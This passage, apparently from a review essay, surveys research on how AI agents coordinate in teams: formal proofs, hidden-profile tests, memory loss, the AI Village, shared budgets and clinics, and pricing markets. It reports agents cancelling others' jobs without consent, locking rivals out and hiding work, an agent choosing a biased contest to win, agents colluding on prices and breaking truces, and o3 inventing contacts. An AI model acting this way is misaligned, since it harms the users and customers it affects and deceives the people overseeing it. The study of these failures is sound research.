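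Proof sketches loosen this limit, because an agent can prove step 458 on the assumption that step 457 is true. Software teams do something similar when they agree on what a database will return and write the payment service before the database exists. Many jobs don't allow this. For example, a café manager can't decide tomorrow's bread order by assuming today's sales, and someone building a diorite wall can't place blocks they don't have yet.

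Automatic checking matters more as a project grows. The model that graded DeliverBench agreed with human experts 93% of the time, which is accurate enough to compare seven systems. A checker with the same accuracy would misjudge about 2,100 of 30,000 theorems, and one false theorem can invalidate everything that relies on it. Lean's check of each step is effectively perfect, so a thousand agents can build on one another's work without having to trust one another.

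But Lean only checks that a proof establishes its statement, and the statement may not mean what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of formally proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person therefore has to approve the main goal, its definitions and the milestones. To make this easier, an agent that has not seen the original mathematics translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics for the person to compare with the original. Nobody has to review the thousands of smaller lemmas, because each one either helps to prove an approved statement or is useless.

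The common record is the easiest of the three to provide, and it works best when its contents are stable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that long formalisations fail because statements gradually change, dependencies become tangled and repairs in one place break work elsewhere. Their system, LeanMarathon, keeps the plan, the proof and the project's status in one file, and has agents challenge the main statements before others start on the proofs. A common record is not enough by itself, since Anthropic's game-building swarms had a shared repository and forum and still produced bad games.

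### How many ordinary projects are like this?

Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary projects meet these conditions. A rough classification of four jobs suggests that few meet them fully and many meet them in part:

| Job | Separable parts | Automatic check | Common record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing discount codes | Mostly, once the parts have an agreed format | Partly, through test purchases | Yes |
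| Preparing a refinancing | Partly, since later files depend on the loan terms | Only for the arithmetic | Yes |
| Running a café | Partly | No, only sales and waste, after the fact | Easy to add |

Failed attempts in mathematics also do little harm. When Lean rejects a proof, the team loses some computing time and tries again, and the abandoned attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem did no lasting damage. By contrast, a café that orders 3,000 rubber gloves has to pay for them. A bank that sends lenders the wrong figures can correct them, but the lenders will remember the error. Large teams make many mistakes even when they succeed, so they suit work in which mistakes do little harm before someone checks the work.

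Companies can change some projects so that agents can check their own work. The shop could fix the format of every message between the web page, the payment service and the database, and then write a test in which a customer orders £100 of goods with a 10% code and must pay £90. An agent could run that test in seconds after every change. But somebody first has to think of the test and decide whether the discount applies before or after tax. And while Lean rejects every gap in a proof, including those nobody foresaw, this test would miss any unforeseen misunderstanding, such as one about what happens when a customer returns half the order.

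## Do agents fail because of what they cannot see or remember?

Misunderstandings like this often start when an agent lacks a fact, which can happen in different ways. If the shop's accountant has always calculated tax after taking off the discount, but nobody ever wrote this down, an agent could read every file the shop owns and still get the tax wrong. Or the agent working on the web page may know that its code subtracts the 10%, while the payment agent, which needs this fact, doesn't. Finally, the payment agent may have learned on Monday that the web page subtracts the discount but lost this by Thursday, because newer messages pushed Monday's out of its context window.

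Each shortage needs a different remedy. Somebody has to ask the accountant for her rule or work it out from old invoices. The web-page agent has to send a message, and the payment agent needs a record that it will read again. Researchers have mostly tested the second and third shortages, because it is hard to build a test around unrecorded facts.

### What another agent knows

Psychologists have long studied groups whose members each hold part of the evidence. According to *Consilience* (2026), a study of the same problem in AI, Stasser and Titus introduced the standard test, the hidden profile, in 1985. Every member receives some shared facts that favour the wrong choice, and some private facts that point to the right choice once the group combines them. Nobody knows which facts the others have.

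Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and a bridge, that East Town has volunteers and a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst option. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water, which together rule out West City. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck, which together rule out East Town. None of these four facts means much alone, so an agent can't easily tell that its own is decisive.

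In a hidden-profile test, the facts needed for a decision are split among the members of a group. In one such test across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The Anthropic experiment with scattered facts, run in August 2026, was also a hidden-profile test, with 400 episodes per model on hiring, investment and property decisions. Only groups running Mythos 5 scored close to a single agent with every fact. Groups running the other models did worse than a coin toss would have.

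The single agent's score is what separates pooling from reasoning. It reads the same facts and faces the same choice, so if it nearly always succeeds, the reasoning is within the model's ability. The group's errors must come from the discussion, either because an agent didn't mention its private fact or because the others gave it too little weight. Li and colleagues also ran the cleaner test, which keeps the group and gives every member all the facts, by making each agent reveal everything in its first message. They also tried two gentler remedies on the same 18 tasks:

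| How the group worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchanged key facts and objections before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Agents revealed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once everyone had the facts, reaching agreement took very little effort. The third method is the most useful in practice because it doesn't require full disclosure. Each agent shares one or two facts that seem relevant and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. A group can read out all of its facts when there are eleven, but members of a project with thousands have to judge which ones the others lack.

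Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, uses another benchmark, Silo-Bench, to argue the opposite, that agents mainly fail to reason over the information they have exchanged. The two accounts could both be right, but for different jobs. Ruling out a bridge takes two facts, while other jobs require an agent to combine many partial results, which is harder than sending them.

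Telling agents to be more open-minded could make other problems worse. Anthropic also tested whether an agent could spot a liar among four scouts whose reports partly overlapped. As the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Giving more weight to a lone voice will help an agent on hidden profiles but make it easier for a lone liar to mislead. Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they told one agent in four to dissent. Accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

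People find these tasks hard too. On the same three tasks, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion therefore gave people about 54% of the improvement they would have got from having all the facts, compared with about 31% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and nobody has published human scores on Anthropic's tasks, so Mythos 5 may already pool facts better than people do.

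To pool facts without sharing everything it knows, an agent has to keep track of what its partners know. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, cite earlier work in which models scored above 80% on understanding a joint task but below 40% on questions about a partner's knowledge. They then examined 242 logs of failed teamwork, nearly all from one system, and 39 (16%) met their criteria for a clear case of this weakness. In one, a Spotify agent needed an access token, but its supervisor was working with account passwords. The true share could be higher, because some of the others were too ambiguous to classify, but many failures between agents seem to have other causes.

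### Losing track in a long context

An agent can also lose facts that it once had. GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 generation have context windows of about a million tokens, but models use long contexts less well than short ones, a decline that researchers call context rot. *CORVUS* (2026) reviews the evidence, including experiments where models overlooked information in the middle of a long prompt and others where longer inputs hurt performance even when the model had found the right passage. Models also differ in how well they retrieve information from large windows. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on retrieving items from about a million tokens of text, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% while Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%.

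Developers therefore often shorten the context before it is full. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Codex does this before 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what GPT-5.6 can accept. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), most agents summarise their work either when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what they are doing. An agent could have to summarise halfway through comparing two versions of the payment code, and the summary might not preserve the comparison.

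*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how four open-weight models fail in long web searches. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or offered an answer it was unsure of in 58% of attempts, often long before its context window was full. This became more likely as failed searches accumulated in the context. Telling the model to keep looking made almost no difference, but replacing the earlier searches with a summary cut such endings to 1.4% and raised correct answers from 34% to 49%. In another 42% of attempts, the agent ran out of turns or space without answering. An agent managing a project also accumulates setbacks in its context, and after a week of them it may abandon a plan that would have worked.

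Delegation can help with this. Xia and colleagues let a main agent send parts of a search to subagents, which returned only their conclusions. Qwen3.5's average accuracy rose from 54% to 65%, a larger gain than it got from any kind of summary or trimming. GLM-4.7 also improved, but summaries helped it more. Xia and colleagues conclude that the models best at working as agents gain most from subagents.

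*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that shortening the context can hurt agents' performance. Nine older and mostly small models worked through artificial tasks, such as updating several account balances in sequence. Their success fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell faster when Mittal shortened the context. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the amount of text, causes the decline. This is compatible with the result for the search agents, because they lost mostly records of failed attempts, while Mittal's agents lost their own intermediate work.

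### What agents carry from one task to the next

External memory keeps facts outside the context window and returns some of them when the agent needs them. An agent can write notes in a file that it reads at the start of each session. Software can replace old messages with a summary, or store many short entries and retrieve the few that best match the current task. Any of these methods could lose the fact behind the £81 error, which is that the web page subtracts the discount. The agent may not think to note it, a summary may reduce it to "discount finished", and a search for "tax" may not return an entry about the web page.

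Memory can also make agents perform worse. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study in which agents that only added to their memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while agents with no memory scored 0.31. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired several kinds of faulty code and stored the skills they learned. The same skills raised or lowered overall performance depending only on whether agents could retrieve them for other kinds of repair.

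*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps agents. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that has no documentation. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and a column labelled "vrf" records whether a review is verified. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so remembering these conventions helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

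Each system worked through the questions once with its history and once starting afresh every time. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves when it has its history, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without history and 55 with it gains 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation kept in its context, gained about that much (25.4%). GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the same method, but only 7.8% with a notepad it maintained itself and 8.6% with a more elaborate "playbook" that cost more than three times as much to run. A system that retrieved the ten most relevant memories gained 20.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with the plain history. Agents often stuck to early mistakes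 even after feedback showed they were wrong.

A newer test suggests that experience mostly saves time. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and the other started each problem with nothing. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents did better with a history. The early lead would matter to a manager with a launch date. The fresh agents caught up because they could quickly run experiments to rediscover what the others knew, but an agent can't rediscover a client's preferences or the reasons for last year's decision that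 way.

Projects last longer than these tests, and there seems to be no controlled test of agents' memory over several weeks.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is the closest thing to such a test. Its agents have their own computers and memory files, share a group chat, and pursue open-ended goals for one to three weeks at a time. The research group AI Digest started it in 2025 with four agents. Kozobarich (2026), who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it now has 27 agents, which run for eight hours a day. After 40 actions, an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, then start a new session with that file in its prompt. If the file gets too long, the agent condenses it.

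Kozobarich writes that this compression makes agents forget things and repeat work, and also makes them too sure of what they remember. A note that an agent "checked the document thoroughly" may survive several summaries after the doubts about the check have disappeared, and other agents can then build on it. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. This differs from the failure in the hidden-profile tests, where true facts spread too little.

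The Village's agents write a lot that nobody reads. They produce onboarding guides but don't tell new agents where to find them, and they record lessons that they later relearn. They can now search the Village's whole history, but Kozobarich found that they still make little practical use of it.

An agent may fail to act even on information in its own memory. In May 2026 the agents spent a day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent duplicate messages despite having saved a rule against it, and AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes its explanation that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocked duplicates automatically. Similarly, compulsory procedures helped Anthropic's shop because they didn't depend on the agent remembering to follow advice.

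The Village is weak evidence about how often any of this happens. It has only one copy of each model, with one history, so nobody can tell whether a bad habit comes from the model or from something in its memory file. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded its own misclicks as system errors and then expected more errors. The agents also work largely by clicking on screens, which older models did badly. In a few trials, the organisers gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group, though Tekofsky points out that unreliable models may have held back the good ones.

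### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The Village's agents at least have records to consult. Some people argue that most of a manager's value comes from what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called "tacit" knowledge, which people have but can't fully explain. An experienced manager at the shop knows that when one programmer says "nearly done", he means another week, that the finance director rejects any request without a cost estimate, and that the last attempt to change payment providers failed because two people quarrelled. She learned these things on the job, often from her own mistakes. An agent that starts every assignment afresh can't build up this knowledge, so by this argument a more intelligent model could still be a poor manager.

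One reply is that an agent with access to the company's records could work out most of this knowledge, even though nobody has written it down. Old messages show when the programmer said he was nearly done, and the code repository shows when he finished. An agent could calculate his average delay, perhaps more accurately than a manager who remembers only the worst cases. In a small example from Asawa and colleagues' test, nobody told the agents that the database listed electronics prices in cents, but they could find out from the data.

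Wider access would help, but agents would still miss relevant information. Ten years of email won't fit in a context window, so an agent has to search it, and it won't search for the finance director's old rejections if it doesn't suspect that she has strong views. Some knowledge is also never recorded. An employee who is thinking of resigning may tell a manager he trusts, in person, but probably wouldn't if he knew that an agent would read a transcript.

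The other reply is that agents will learn on the job as people do. *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026) describes a Google system that extracts general strategies from an agent's successes and failures and saves them for later tasks. Agents would even have an advantage over people, because copies can share a memory file, while a manager who leaves takes much of her knowledge with her. But agents don't yet seem to learn well from experience. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, the maximum gain was 25% even with feedback after every question, whereas managers often wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

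*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. It has 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in a particular job. Later assignments build on earlier ones, including on what the agent has learned about a user's preferences and the profession's conventions. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment. These figures understate how well it did on individual assignments, because a failure also counts against every later assignment in the series. An agent that passed 76% of the assignments it reached, without improving or declining, would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete 25% of the series. The scores are therefore consistent with an agent that is fairly good at each assignment,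 and we can't tell from them how much it learned from earlier ones.

Some unstated requirements are common knowledge and don't depend on experience in a particular company. Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to "buy me new shoes", which should realise that size and budget matter. If it ignores them, six months in the job might not help. The tacit-knowledge argument is strongest for facts about particular people and past events. Today's agents do struggle with tacit knowledge, but mostly because of poor learning and limited access, which developers and companies can improve.

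### How much each shortage explains

Unwritten facts explain almost none of the measured coordination gap, because CooperBench and the puzzle tests gave the agents all the information they needed. Such facts may still explain much of the difference between an AI manager and an experienced human one, but nobody has measured that difference. Researchers could do so by giving an agent, a newly hired manager and a long-serving manager the same project and the same records. The long-serving manager's lead over the new one would show roughly how much experience in the company helps.

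Forgetting also explains little of the measured gap, because the tasks are mostly short and forgetting lowers a single agent's score as well as a team's. A team may even forget less, since each subagent needs to remember only its own part. Forgetting matters more for the difference between short and long projects. It probably contributed to the Stockholm café's repeated orders, and it helped cause the failure of the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, before the agents had a shared task graph.

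Facts held by another agent matter most of the three, but how much they matter depends on the task. They account for nearly all of the gap in hidden-profile tasks, since full disclosure almost eliminates it. They matter less in building software, where a lack of communication explained about a quarter of the CooperBench failures that Khatua and colleagues reviewed. That sample was small, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 16% to 40%.

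More often, an agent had the information from its partner and ignored it. Opus 4.7 likewise had its rule against duplicate messages but did not follow it, and agents in the clinic of another benchmark, MAMUBench, had the relevant facts but did not act on them. Better messages or a larger memory would not have been enough to prevent these failures. An agent may ignore a fact because it isn't in the habit of checking, or because using that fact would work against the person it serves.

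## What happens when agents serve people with different interests?

Most of the agents described so far worked for one person or toward one goal. An agent that acts for its own client may have a reason to ignore a colleague's request, so conflicting interests could also cause failures. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested this by comparing a single agent that serves everybody with a team in which each person has a separate agent. They used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen 3.8 Max.

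Their 77 scenarios cover four settings, in which people share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for releasing software, or a group order or booking. The researchers plan to publish 74 of the scenarios, all but the three about software queues, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Current models can handle each person's request separately. The shared resource can't satisfy everyone in full, but a reasonable compromise always exists. Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

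### A budget that nobody manages

In one scenario, four researchers have jobs waiting to run overnight on a shared cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | They are evidence for Monday's launch decision, so every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | They are for a paper, but the later ones add less |
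| Omar | 40 | 72 million | They are routine checks, so drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after about five hours. Most need 15 hours, so every job stops unfinished and the whole budget is wasted. A sensible plan would be to cancel Omar's and Rosa's jobs, run all of Nadia's, and use the remaining 28 million tokens for Viktor's first five. Any agent can cancel any job, and the agents can message each other.

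The researchers scored each run by the value of the jobs finished, as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan. Across 25 scenarios with 4 to 16 users, a single Opus 5 agent averaged 64%, a team that could exchange messages averaged 30%, and a team that couldn't averaged 7%. Sonnet 5 averaged 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three setups.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams used different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished, and this was the factor most closely associated with their lower scores.

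Some models were less passive. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Some jobs had to be cut, and an agent that cut them without asking at least made the decision, although the owners would have had good reason to complain.

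Teams with a lead that had no jobs of its own outscored leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 points. This held both when only the lead could change jobs and when the lead gave advice that the other agents were told to follow. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, the team also beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. But this comparison favours the lead, because the researchers warned it against giving everyone an equal share and told the single agent only to do its best for everyone.

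### Patients, releases and dinner

The clinic is fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone else's routine appointment to a new time. Each caller has an agent, and a team has 17 to 52 agents. In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, rings to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter later rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. The antibiotic can interfere with warfarin, so he needs the test today.

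The researchers also ran a version in which the patient explains everything in one call. The table shows how many percentage points more often the single agent succeeded than the team:

| Model | Patient gives all the facts | Facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 8 |

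For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap appears only when the facts are scattered, which suggests that missing context causes it. Opus 5 and Qwen lost about as much when the patient gave all the facts at once. Opus 5 agents also scored 11.5 points higher when they couldn't message each other, on the runs that both kinds of team completed.

Agents that missed an urgent patient were often too accommodating. Of the missed patients who had given all the facts, Opus 5 agents booked 75% for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer alternatives such as a waiting list or self-care advice. The most effective fix was a set of three instructions: don't send an urgent patient elsewhere, act on what you hear about other patients, and make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%. The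 single agent, which didn't receive them, scored 84.3%.

In the release queue, four people each want a software fix released before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes on the only test machine, but 105 minutes remain. The best plan is to release the three more important fixes, including one for a security hole, and drop a minor one that affects examples in the documentation. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the value of that plan, and the single agent achieved 79%. A lead without guidance lowered the team's score to 38%. With a lead, a priority order from the release manager and an immediate announcement that the last fix was out, the team reached 95%.

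Most of the improvement came from telling agents the priority order. Opus 5 agents that knew it reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when the researchers also told them to drop the last fix. The researchers ran these variants only four or five times per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

Group orders failed for another reason: teams often did not honour a person's request to forgo an expensive option. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius has coeliac disease, but his notes ask his agent not to spend the team's money on an expensive gluten-free main course. If he has two side dishes instead, everyone can eat well for $91.90. Over all 25 scenarios, Opus 5 teams honoured this kind of request 44% of the time, compared with 88% for the single agent.

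In at least 94% of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But the agent had the request in its context window at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model. Giving a lead sole control of the checkout made no difference, but blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages helped a great deal.

| Setting | Team score (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent for everyone | Successful fix | Result |
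|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% | A lead that ranks jobs by value | Beat the single agent in groups of four and eight |
| Clinic | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% | Three instructions about booking | 95% / 92% |
| Release queue | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% | A lead, a priority order and an early cut | 97% / 97% |
| Group orders | 44% / 37% | 88% / 75% | No checkout with unread messages | Rescued 73% / 62% of failed runs, against 46% / 30% for a plain rerun |

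### Is this a conflict of interest?

Very little of the loss seems to come from agents fighting for their clients. Rosa and Omar had both told their agents that their jobs could wait. Without those jobs, Nadia's and Viktor's jobs exceed the budget by only 26 million tokens, and Viktor had said that his later runs matter least. Darius asked for less than his share. An agent that did what its client wanted would have yielded in all these cases.

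The clinic's agents would have done better if they had been more loyal to their own patients. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that the usual ways of framing, training and measuring agents largely leave out the need to defend a client from the other party in a conversation. Anthropic similarly suspected that training its AI shopkeeper to be helpful had made it too friendly to customers.

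The release queue is the best evidence that incentives weren't the main problem. Agents that learned the release manager's order still had the same clients, and the one whose fix mattered least still stood to lose. A purely self-interested agent would have kept pushing. In moral hazard models of teamwork, workers know what would help but would rather not do it, whereas the trouble here was mostly that nobody had decided what should come first.

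But a priority order can change an agent's goal as well as its knowledge. If the marketing agent at the online shop learns that finance decides how to calculate discounts, it may stop trying to win that argument. The fix therefore shows that any conflict was easy to settle, but not that there was none.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the team had more agents than the single-agent setup and each agent had more clients to consider. The researchers had a control in which one agent served one person who owned all the jobs, but they didn't test a team whose agents all served that person. Such a team would help show how much of the gap came from dividing the work and how much came from serving clients with different interests. Pairs of GPT-5 agents lost 20 points on CooperBench even though they had no clients to disagree about, so dividing the work could account for much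 of the gap here too.

Agents representing different people can sometimes trade successfully. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, participants told Claude what they wanted to trade, and each got an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals with the other agents. The participants then met to swap the items. Each trade needed only two parties to agree, and either could walk away. By contrast, the computing budget required a decision about many people's jobs at once, and doing nothing wasted everybody's tokens.

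### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Conflicting interests matter more when no compromise exists. In Anthropic's experiment, three agents each tried to rewrite the same program in a different language, and the program could end up in only one of them. Anthropic gave the agents four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model. The agents often assumed at first that their rivals were impeding them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, hid their own and sometimes locked each other out.

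Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out, and dozens were unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

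Mythos agents often locked the others out first, then reversed this and negotiated, so the improvement did not come from gentler behaviour throughout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. Telling the agents at the start that each had a legitimate but incompatible assignment could show how much of the hostility was a misunderstanding.

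A truce was not always good for the people who gave the instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three programming languages. The agent assigned Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other agents gave up their assignments, though they couldn't learn from a speed contest why their clients had wanted particular languages. Three human contractors in this position would probably have phoned their clients. Many of the agents that made peace did, sensibly, ask for a person to step in.

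### Rivals that cooperate too well

Agents that should compete sometimes cooperate. If several shops sell the same product and customers choose the cheapest, each shop has a reason to undercut the rest until the price is close to cost. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market like this, gave them the same wholesale price, and told them to maximise their own profits. Agents that could message each other privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a private channel matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

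These agents coordinated without a leader, and some without a single message, which is more than the teams sharing a computing budget could do. But a price is a single number that everyone can see, and a high one benefits all the sellers at the expense of customers, who had no part in the agreement, whereas dividing the budget meant telling some people that they would get nothing that night. Agents therefore seem able to coordinate when the agreement is simple and none of the parties to it has to lose.

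Agreements to keep prices high are also easy to break. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulation by Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines. They all bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If 300 customers split evenly at $2.15, each machine makes a profit of $65. If they all go to the machine charging $2.14, it makes $192. Nothing enforced the agreement, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models knew each other only by pseudonyms.

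TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price fixing might break US competition law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. A model can evidently be willing to collude and still be an unreliable partner.

Whether collusion lasts depends partly on what the agents see and how often they set prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw their rivals' full price history. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing less often moved toward competitive prices when they faced each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient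 agents sustain high prices and that most differences between agents weaken collusion, although a larger model can lead a smaller one into it.

Changing pricing agents' incentives reduces collusion more than warning them does. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two agents set prices for 300 periods without being told to collude. With a prompt that stressed protecting profits, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs. Adding a warning reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Making expected damages grow with the overcharge brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set prices at random had the largest effect. These experiments used one fairly cheap model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the ranking of these measures may differ for other models.

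### Reputation, contracts and authority

People with different interests cooperate partly because others remember how they behaved, courts enforce their contracts, and somebody has the right to settle disputes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two on six models, using games in which the players do best overall if they all cooperate, but each gains by defecting. In one game, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. The newer models almost always defected.

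A contract can remove the temptation. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 points for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 2, so it no longer pays. Players could also hand their decision to a mediator, which for example might cooperate only if the other player did the same. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates:

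| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A binding contract | 80% |

Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated with somebody else than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a partner's history.

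*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations. Five agents needed four votes to agree on a project, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. Agents that rated each other after each round of talks identified the saboteur within a few rounds. But the ratings clearly increased agreements, by up to 23 points, only when the researchers also told the agents how to use them. Anthropic likewise found that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

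Authority helps if the person or agent in charge has a basis for deciding. The lead in the computing cluster knew to rank jobs by value, but the lead in the release queue had no such rule at first and did harm. In the group orders, the agents needed to read a message, and putting one of them in charge of the checkout did not make it read the message. Before adding a lead agent, a company should therefore find out whether its agents are missing a decision, a rule or a message.

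Agents mostly lack these supports outside experiments. Anthropic points out that they have no reputation to lose, no access to courts and no colleagues who remember them. A vending agent that broke its word under a pseudonym could return under another. The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' games worked because software made the payments automatically, whereas the $2.15 price floor was only a promise. The people and companies behind the agents do have reputations and can go to court. Making each agent's actions traceable to its principal is therefore one remedy, because it gives the principal a reason to care how the agent behaves, although the agent may still need instructions to take this into account.

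Using one agent for everybody avoids some of these problems, but that agent has to know who may see what and whose decision counts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* notes that developers have optimised most existing systems for a single principal. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *ORG-AGENT* (2026) that an agent serving an organisation needs explicit rules on authority, access to information and the handling of conflicting requests. The shop's finance and marketing departments could share such an agent because the owner can write those rules and overrule both departments. Two competing shops have no common owner to write the rules or overrule them, and a shared agent that knew both shops' costs and set both their prices could fix prices without sending a message.

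## Have models been trained to coordinate?

Many team failures have causes other than missing facts or rival clients. CooperBench agents often ignored what a partner had just told them, and agents in the clinic had the facts about an urgent patient but still offered a later day. Models may behave this way because their training rewards them for finishing their own assignments and never for running a project. Some developers have begun to train models to lead teams, and their results give a first idea of how much this helps.

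### Learning from tasks with a quick check

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and earns a reward for good results. For a programming task, a common method works roughly like this:

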